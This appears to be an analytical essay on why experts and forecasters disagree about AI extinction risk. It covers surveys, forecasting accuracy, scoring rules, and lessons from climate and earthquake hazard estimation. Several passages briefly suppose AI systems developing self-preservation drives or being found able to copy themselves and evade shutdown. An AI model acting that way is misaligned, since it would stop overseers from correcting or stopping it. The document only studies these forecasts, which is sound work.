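On this evidence, much of the dispute is about timing. When asked when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before companies and governments adopt new systems. One said their view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

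But the groups nearly agreed partly because the question was broader, counting a world in which AI makes most people miserable the same as one in which everyone is dead. They remained far apart on the outcomes at the centre of the dispute. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI will intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Even for an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the figures were 32% and 1%. It is also hard to put much weight on forecasts for the year 3023, since participants themselves thought that forecasts for 2100 were speculative.

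Some of the remaining disagreement seemed to go beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. One concerned participant, called Teshi in the study, noticed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive. As with the six-step chains of 80% probabilities, either method can produce a confident answer from modest assumptions. After eight weeks of discussion, participants still had not agreed on which list to start from.

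### Where other studies locate the disagreement

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a larger survey, attributes the disagreement to unfamiliarity. It covered 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an agent and develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

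People in the first cluster knew less about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek things like resources and its own survival whatever its final goal. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

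The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The correlations are not strong either, and knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the concept well, argued about it for weeks, and still thought it had not been shown to make extinction likely. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain why some machine-learning researchers give low estimates, but it cannot explain why these sceptics do.

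Field also tested whether reading a short text would change respondents' views. Each person rated nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts shifted views significantly. This is weak evidence that arguments don't work, because only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and they read for only a few minutes. The survey did find some common ground. While 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents believed both.

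Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into conclusions and their premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. In 82% of 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The figure was only 37% for conclusions about AI and jobs, where an optimist and a pessimist are often talking about different things.

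The speakers rarely disagreed about current facts or values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology similarly. They differ on how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people will be able to recover from failures. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* traced the wider dispute to whether the behaviour of complex systems is deliberately designed or emerges unplanned.

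This supports the first step of the argument from disagreement, because it suggests that the two sides accept much of the same evidence. But a forecast about how quickly AI will improve is already close to the matter in dispute, so learning that the speakers disagree about forecasts explains less than it seems to. The method also relies on guesses about unstated premises. The language models supplied at least one such premise for 76% of the conclusions. The reasons someone gives on a podcast may also differ from their actual reasons for holding a view.

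*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, which is designed to remove disagreements that rest on confusion. Experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and answer again, so those who misread a definition can correct themselves. Anonymity also makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The study took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025, asking them to divide their probability among five levels of harm for each of 24 risks. On average, they gave substantial probability both to catastrophic harm and to the middle of the scale, which suggests that they expected some harm but were unsure how much.

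Even after three rounds, experts may have had different disasters in mind when they rated the top level of harm, which covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world. The figures are also averages for the whole panel, so they do not show whether the experts disagreed with one another or were each unsure.

### An audience that changed its mind

People can change their estimates of AI risk in an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys from the Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then talked for 35 minutes with a moderator who raised objections, before questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who completed the surveys both before and after, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median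 moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may have been learning from arguments the experts already knew and had no reason to update on again, or they may have been swayed by a skilled speaker because they did not know the replies. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, wrote the study, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard.

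The event did not bring the audience's estimates closer together, at least across levels of knowledge. Beforehand, knowledge of the subject had no significant correlation with people's estimates, but afterwards those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more. A debate between two well-matched speakers might have had a different effect, but this audience heard one advocate and a moderator.

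### Missing evidence, different priors or motivated reasoning

The adversarial collaboration makes the first step of the argument more plausible than it was after the tournament. The participants were capable, had read much of the same material and could state each other's case. They did not have all the same evidence, because careers in forecasting elections and in studying AI had given them different experience that they could not fully share through reading. But if the gap between their estimates had come mainly from facts and arguments that only one group had, two months should have closed more of it.

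Perhaps nobody yet has the evidence that would settle the disagreement. If so, discussion could not have supplied it, and the estimates should converge only as AI develops. That would fit with how each group says it would change its mind: the sceptics want to see dangerous behaviour before they believe in it, and the concerned group would become a little less worried if it did not appear.

Different priors would produce the same lack of movement. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the groups began with different priors and got little new evidence from talking to each other. After the collaboration, the concerned group's median odds were about 200 times the sceptics', and evidence whose strength both sides agreed on would not change that ratio. Evidence 25 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming would lower the concerned group's median from 20% to 1%, and the two sides would then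 hardly differ in practice. Raising the sceptics' median to even 50% would require evidence about 830 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming. Years without trouble could therefore bring agreement sooner than a few frightening incidents, unless the incidents were very hard to explain away.

There is less evidence for motivated reasoning, though it would be surprising if it played no part. People may have kept their views through months of argument for other reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which evidence tailored to a person's particular conspiracy belief reduced it substantially and durably, although many people had attributed such beliefs to motivated reasoning. Believers who seemed immune to evidence may not have seen the right evidence. The three concerned participants who lowered their estimates because governments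 were taking notice also moved away from their own side's position, and people defending a position do not usually do that.

These results weaken the second step, because groups with different priors and little new evidence would stay apart whether or not the total evidence favoured a particular probability. Someone who thinks the total evidence also determines the right prior can reply that one side's prior must be unreasonable. But the study was not designed to show which side's prior that was, and the eight weeks of discussion did not show it.

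Later observations could help distinguish between the explanations, because many of the participants' answers to the 2030 questions are on record. Suppose evaluators announce that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic has said that this would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%. If sceptics accept the finding and raise their estimates, their earlier position looks like an honest response to missing evidence or a low prior. If they decide instead that the test was flawed, and the concerned group finds equally good reasons to ignore a reassuring result, motivated reasoning becomes the better explanation. One broken prediction would not prove it, because participants have already misjudged what would change their minds. Concerned participants generally expected new policies to affect their estimates very little, but several later changed their estimates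 because of new policies.

It would take longer to learn whether the two sides disagree because evidence is missing or because their priors differ. If both update as they promised and a run of results brings their odds together, they were mostly waiting for evidence on which they had made different predictions. If they agree about the strength of every result and their odds are still 200 times apart, the difference was in their priors. The test works only if people say in advance what each result would mean. LeCun and Soares interpreted the Hugging Face break-in after it had happened, and each thought it fitted what he already believed.

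## Whether past accuracy shows whose estimate to trust

Most of the outcomes that would show which group updates honestly are still years away. A government that wants to weigh the two groups sooner could compare their past accuracy without judging the arguments about AI directly. This works only if people who are accurate on questions with known answers are also accurate about extinction.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

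The 2022 tournament included short-range questions partly to test this. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects that included AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and a slightly better one, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

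In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusted estimates of extinction risk should choose the superforecasters' lower ones over the AI experts', because earlier research had found that experts forecast worse than trained generalists. The experts did no worse on these 38 questions, which removes that reason for preferring the lower estimates.

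The experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
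| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. All four largely reflect the same fact, that AI improved faster than expected, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. If they were independent, they would together be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts, and a government that had trusted both groups equally would have a strong reason to prefer the experts on AI progress.

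The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts expect a lot of the technology they work on, and this proved correct for AI but not for climate technology.

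Tournament participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing the most accurate group would have. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts on questions of this kind, but weaker evidence for pooling estimates of extinction risk, because a median does not correct an error that most forecasters share, such as the one they made about AI progress.

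The organisers had hoped that participants' accuracy on short-range forecasts would help them judge long-range ones. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose risk estimates are most credible.

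Past accuracy could still be weakly correlated with risk estimates. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, especially since several are about the same trends, and a rough measure makes any correlation look smaller than it is. With at most 169 participants, the study could also easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1. But a correlation that weak would help little in choosing between estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

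### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had reason to favor this conclusion, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he counts his own forecasts among the failures. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

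Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread slow starts on tests, because going from 2% to 4% on many of them takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be close to a high one.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five technical tests, including FrontierMath, fairly close on two more, and much too low on the fifth, a test of hacking skills. The forecasters also expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, about half the true figure.

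These forecasters were unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their results don't show that worried people forecast AI better than sceptical superforecasters, because they were forecasting one year ahead, with more recent information than the tournament's participants had in 2022, and the survey attracted few sceptics to compare them with. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were also no more accurate than those who expected them later.

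Other worried forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

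LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, lets researchers follow the same kinds of forecaster over time. Its median forecasts have usually been too low.

| Forecasters and date | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | 14% on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
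| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | By the end of 2026, AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

A single result can make a forecast look more wrong than it was. The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and a reader commented below it that 33% meant solving five problems out of 15. Together, the best models had already solved three of the 15, although no single model had solved more than one. Still, the errors in the table are all in the same direction, or soon will be if progress continues.

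The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics is harder to judge. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) the probability that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the median as 60%, with a quarter of estimates below 30% and a quarter above 81%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the problems. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

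The experts' 60% was not a bad estimate of whether a solution would come by 2040, because they thought one more likely than not and OpenAI has now published one. But it was a poor guide to timing, since someone who assumed the same chance in each year until 2040 would have given the first year only about 6%. Other forecasters were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median date for a result of this kind was about 2054, and Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

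Forecasters have since raised their expectations, superforecasters more than experts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On one measure, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. Their median date for AI that can usually complete eight-hour software tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts.

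### Fast progress and the chance of catastrophe

If superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, their estimates of extinction risk may also be too low. This inference is stronger if their low estimates come from expecting slow progress than if they come from thinking that even rapid progress would be fairly safe.

A forecaster might see a 10% chance of rapid progress, and give catastrophe a 2% chance if progress is rapid and 0.2% if it is not. Their overall estimate would be 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median in the tournament. Even if they became certain of rapid progress, their estimate would rise only about fivefold, to 2%, which is still a tenth of the concerned group's 20%.

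The correction may be even smaller for the sceptics in the 2023 study. Like the concerned group, they gave about a 90% chance that AI will surpass people in nearly all cognitive work by 2100. If a sceptic's 0.12% estimate comes entirely from futures with such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise the estimate to only 0.13%. Nearly all of the disagreement between the groups is about what happens after it arrives.

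The date still matters. If the delay between powerful AI and AI that displaces humans is shorter than the sceptics thought, some of the harm they expected in later centuries could come before 2100. People would also have less time to learn to control the systems.

The sceptics start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which has repeatedly led forecasters to underestimate AI's progress on tests. If the same assumption explains why they consider extinction so unlikely even with powerful AI, those errors should make them less confident about extinction too. In their defence, a formula that predicted no change did better than the average participant across the tournament's 38 questions. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. AI can evidently do much better on tests than people expected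 without changing the world as quickly.

Forecasts of dangerous abilities are more relevant than forecasts of test scores. At the start of 2025, OpenAI rated its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as "medium". The median forecaster in Epoch AI's review gave a 30% chance that the company would raise this to "high" during the year, and it did. Many had doubted that AI could give people with little training meaningful help in creating such threats. The higher rating is a reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner, but it is a company's judgment of what its models could help someone do, and does not show how often such help would lead to a disaster.

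### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an enormous record of ordinary forecasts would not show which to believe, because the usual scoring rules barely penalise overestimating very unlikely events.

Two rules are common. If *p* is the forecast probability that an event will happen, the scores are:

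| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brier score** | (1 − p)² | p² | 0; higher is worse |
| **Logarithmic score** | log p | log(1 − p) | 0; more negative is worse |

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules both reward honest forecasts, but they penalize confident mistakes differently. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of one in a million gets almost exactly 1, so the second forecaster does only slightly worse. Their logarithmic scores are about −4.6 and −13.8, so the second forecaster does much worse under that rule. If the event does not happen, both forecasters get nearly perfect scores under either rule.

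Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that. F is therefore the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that F's record looks better than G's.

The calculation assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events, and that the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one event in a hundred then has a true probability below 1%, and G makes no mistakes on the rest. On the events below 1%, F's average advantage is at most about 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is a hundred times smaller, about 0.0001 and 0.000001.

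Luck easily hides differences that small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically misses its expected value by

√(0.1/N)

For F to stand out, this error must be well below F's advantage. If the lowest probability G ever gives is ε, that takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. Here ε is 0.01, so the numbers are a hundred million and a trillion. With a hundred million forecasts, the typical error is about 0.00003, a third of F's advantage under the logarithmic score.

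No individual could make that many forecasts, and even all the forecasting platforms together may not have enough of them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

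These enormous numbers assume that F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get an easier set. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. That is still too many for one person, who would have to answer ten a day for 27 years.

Far fewer questions would be needed if they were all about rare events. Someone who gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance should expect about three to happen, with only a 5% chance that none do. If the true probabilities are all one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and the 1% forecasts will look too high. If they really are 1%, at least one event will probably happen, and anyone who said one in a million will look badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of rare events "empirically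 undetectable".

The harder problem is finding 300 questions that resemble extinction from AI. A forecaster might be accurate in giving coups or epidemics a 1% chance and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about AI. The events would also have to be unrelated, because 300 questions about disasters that could all follow from the same advance in AI would provide little more evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than one question.

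### What can be scored by 2030

Forecasters can reply that if extinction is the last of several steps, people who disagree about it should also disagree about some of the earlier steps, and their forecasts of those can be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at the same task, and Narayanan is one of LEAP's co-authors. But they object that milestones with clear answers often mean little. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

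Researchers can look for more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three skilled generalists about what would change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their own estimates of extinction risk would change if it happened. The researchers compared some of these questions with popular ones from forecasting sites. They used the measure of information from the adversarial collaboration, on which learning whether AI will cause extinction counts as 100%.

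Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best, at 3.55%, asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. A popular question about human-machine parity scored 0.14%. The most informative question, at 6.34%, was about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, but it runs to 2050. Only eight people gave these ratings, and they were fairly sceptical about the risk. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that specialists learn more from questions about AI's abilities and whether people can align it with human goals, while superforecasters care more about concrete harms.

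Several sets of forecasts can be checked in 2030. Participants in the tournament forecast investment in computer research, employment in rich countries, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. They also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Most of the events in the adversarial collaboration will also have known outcomes by then. In LEAP's ninth survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's report, panelists forecast smaller disasters caused by AI, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model.

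Conditional forecasts could test the most important judgment, how much harm a given level of AI would do. Forecasters might estimate how likely AI is to cause a deadly accident by 2030 if progress is rapid, and separately if it is slow. The estimate that matches the actual pace of progress can then be scored. If progress is rapid, this would test a sceptic's expectation that it would be nearly harmless, regardless of how fast they had expected progress to be.

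Conditional forecasts are a limited guide to policy because, as Alexander explains, they do not show what causes what. For instance, accidents might be more likely in cases where governments restrict AI only because governments restrict it after seeing signs of danger. An analyst can allow for this by adding other conditions, such as whether there have been earlier accidents, but ten yes-or-no conditions produce more than a thousand combinations. AI forecasters could work through them all, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

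The results in 2030 may also favour one side much more strongly than the other. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. A positive finding would therefore be 25 times as probable on the concerned group's forecast as on the sceptics', while a negative finding would be only 1.3 times as probable on the sceptics' forecast, because both groups thought it more likely. It would take about 11 independent negative findings like this to favour the sceptics' forecasts by 20 to 1, but only one positive finding to favour the concerned group's by at least that much.

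Even a case that strong would concern only forecasts for 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far it should affect trust in the two groups' estimates for 2100. The tournament's best short-range forecasters did not lean towards either high or low estimates of risk, as they probably would have if accuracy at one range strongly predicted accuracy at the next. The 2030 answers will allow a better test by showing whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of extinction risk from those who do not.

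## How other fields have handled wide expert disagreement

Officials in other fields have had to act on widely differing expert estimates that nobody could check in time. Their experience bears on the second step of the argument from disagreement, that competent people with the same evidence would agree on a probability if the evidence supported one. In climate science and seismology, experts disagreed widely about quantities that researchers later estimated much better. Whether the same could happen for AI depends on what made those better estimates possible.

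### Climate sensitivity

In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews in which 16 leading American climate scientists each gave a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Most thought several degrees of warming was quite possible, but one was confident that the warming would be well under 1 °C.

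In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) argued against averaging experts' answers. When experts hold different models of the climate, the share who favour a model is not the probability that it is right. Inviting a second sceptic would lower the panel's average without anyone learning more about the atmosphere. Keith said that difficulty in combining opinions was a "warning flag" that analysts should try another kind of policy analysis. He thought they too often prepared figures for an imaginary world dictator, when their real audience was many governments with different problems.

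Fifteen years after the first interviews, a study of 14 experts by Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues still found wide disagreement (abstract reprinted in Climate Change Psychology, 2010). For a moderate rise in greenhouse warming, their median forecasts of the temperature increase between 2000 and 2050 ran from 0.8 to 1.8 °C, and some experts' middle 50% ranges did not overlap. Ten of the 14 gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. Most expected research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly over the next 20 years. Roe and Armour (2011) were also pessimistic, calculating that removing the long tail of high sensitivity values would take implausibly large improvements in measurements of the Earth's energy budget or of climate feedbacks.

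These expectations were too pessimistic. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same as in a 1979 American report. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, describes an assessment that narrowed the range to 2.6–3.9 °C, with 66% probability. The IPCC adopted a similar range in 2021.

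The assessment combined three lines of evidence: the physics of processes such as cloud formation, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. If three estimates are each accurate to within 1.5 °C and their errors are independent, the combined estimate is accurate to within about 0.9 °C. If shared assumptions give the errors a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate is accurate only to within 1.2 °C. This problem had been difficult to handle in earlier attempts to combine the evidence, so the new assessment tested how wrong its assumptions would have to be to change the result. Roe and Armour had not considered past climates, which turned out to be strong evidence against very high values.

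The experts' disagreement in 1995 reflected partial ignorance. Research reduced that ignorance, which better interviews could not have done. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating experts' judgments as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

AI researchers also have several lines of evidence, such as trends in AI's abilities, experiments on how models behave, and the history of other technologies. But the lines of evidence on climate sensitivity all concern the same physical quantity, which has affected the Earth's temperature for millions of years. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe from a trend or an experiment requires a theory that connects them, and forecasters disagree about the theory. Their estimates are also much further apart than the ends of the IPCC's old range, which differed by a factor of three.

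Future emissions are a closer parallel, since they depend on politics and inventions. Researchers often publish emissions scenarios without probabilities because they regard the future as deeply uncertain. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) points out that users then sometimes pick a few scenarios or assume that all are equally likely. Ho and colleagues obtained probabilities for emissions in 2100 by asking experts to compare possibilities in pairs. The experts were able to answer, but nobody will know for a long time how accurate their answers were.

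### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates the probability of an outcome separately from its confidence in the finding. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Disagreement therefore lowers confidence in a finding but does not by itself make the finding less probable.

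Under the panel's 2010 guidance, authors can also make more precise statements as their knowledge improves. If they understand a process poorly, they describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. With better knowledge, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and finally a probability or a full distribution. In 2013 the authors gave a range for climate sensitivity but no best estimate, because different lines of evidence supported different values.

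AI forecasters could use the same scheme. A minister would learn more from "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, with low confidence" than from a bare 10% or a refusal to answer. The forecasters would still have to judge how far up the scheme the evidence allows them to go.

Even experts on a well-studied quantity may not have exact probabilities to report. Millner, Calel and colleagues tested this in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty?* by having climate scientists choose between bets on climate sensitivity. An appreciable minority made choices that no single set of probabilities could explain. An interviewer who insists on exact probabilities may therefore make such experts look more certain than they are.

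### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

In the 1980s two organisations estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) for the plants' owners. They had much the same evidence. *Imperfect science* (Hanks, 1997) reports that their median estimates generally agreed, but at several sites their mean estimates differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

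The two studies had consulted experts differently, though there was little sign at the time that this would matter. According to a later NRC history, Livermore sent questionnaires to individual experts, who did not meet and whose answers stayed anonymous. EPRI put a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist in each of its teams, gave every team the same database and held workshops.

Five experts estimated for Livermore how strongly the ground would shake. One gave answers far outside the range of the other four, which moved the arithmetic mean a long way and caused part of the gap.

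Another cause was a technical slip in how Livermore handled uncertainty about the frequency of earthquakes. Seismologists usually describe it with the formula

N = 10^(a − bM)

where N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or more, *a* sets the overall level, and *b* sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. An expert who chooses a higher *b* must also choose a higher *a*, or the formula will no longer match the small earthquakes on record. The experts' inputs to the Livermore study did not link the two.

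Suppose that a region has had one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years, and that *b* could be 0.8 or 1.2.

| a | b | Magnitude 4 or more | Magnitude 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.8 | Once in 10 years | Once in 2,500 years |
| 3.8 | 1.2 | Once in 10 years | Once in 40,000 years |
| 3.8 | 0.8 | 4 a year | Once in 63 years |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | Once in 400 years | Once in 1.6 million years |

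Only the first two rows fit the record, and their estimates for large earthquakes differ by a factor of 16. Allowing all four combinations widens the difference to a factor of 25,000 and makes the mean rate of large earthquakes about 19 times as high as the mean of the first two rows. Bates's simulation of AI risk has a similar weakness because it mixed different people's answers.

According to a National Research Council panel, the gap between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors once Livermore's researchers allowed for how they had obtained the experts' inputs. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, Livermore's estimates remained systematically higher for shaking expected once every ten thousand to one million years, the range that matters most for reactor safety. The commission had studies done to make sure that existing plants could withstand the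 shaking implied by the revised estimates, without waiting for agreement.

So competent people with similar evidence had differed a hundredfold, largely because of procedure, which is a clear counterexample to the second step. But the AI estimates are spread out differently. The earthquake studies had similar medians and very different means, as one would expect if a few extreme answers caused the gap. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the two groups' medians were more than a hundredfold apart, even after long discussion.

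### Representing a community of experts

In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some of its sponsors wanted it to settle which study was right, but it recommended a better procedure instead. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) wrote that a study should represent the range of interpretations that informed specialists could support, and how much credibility each deserved. They did not expect experts to agree on one correct interpretation of a complex question.

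In the most demanding version of the procedure, the experts share data and hear the supporters of rival models defend them. Each expert then stops arguing for a favourite model and evaluates all of them. Finally, each describes how to represent the views of the whole informed community. A facilitator combines these descriptions, giving them equal weight if possible, but can give less weight to an expert who cannot support an unusual position. Independent reviewers follow the work throughout.

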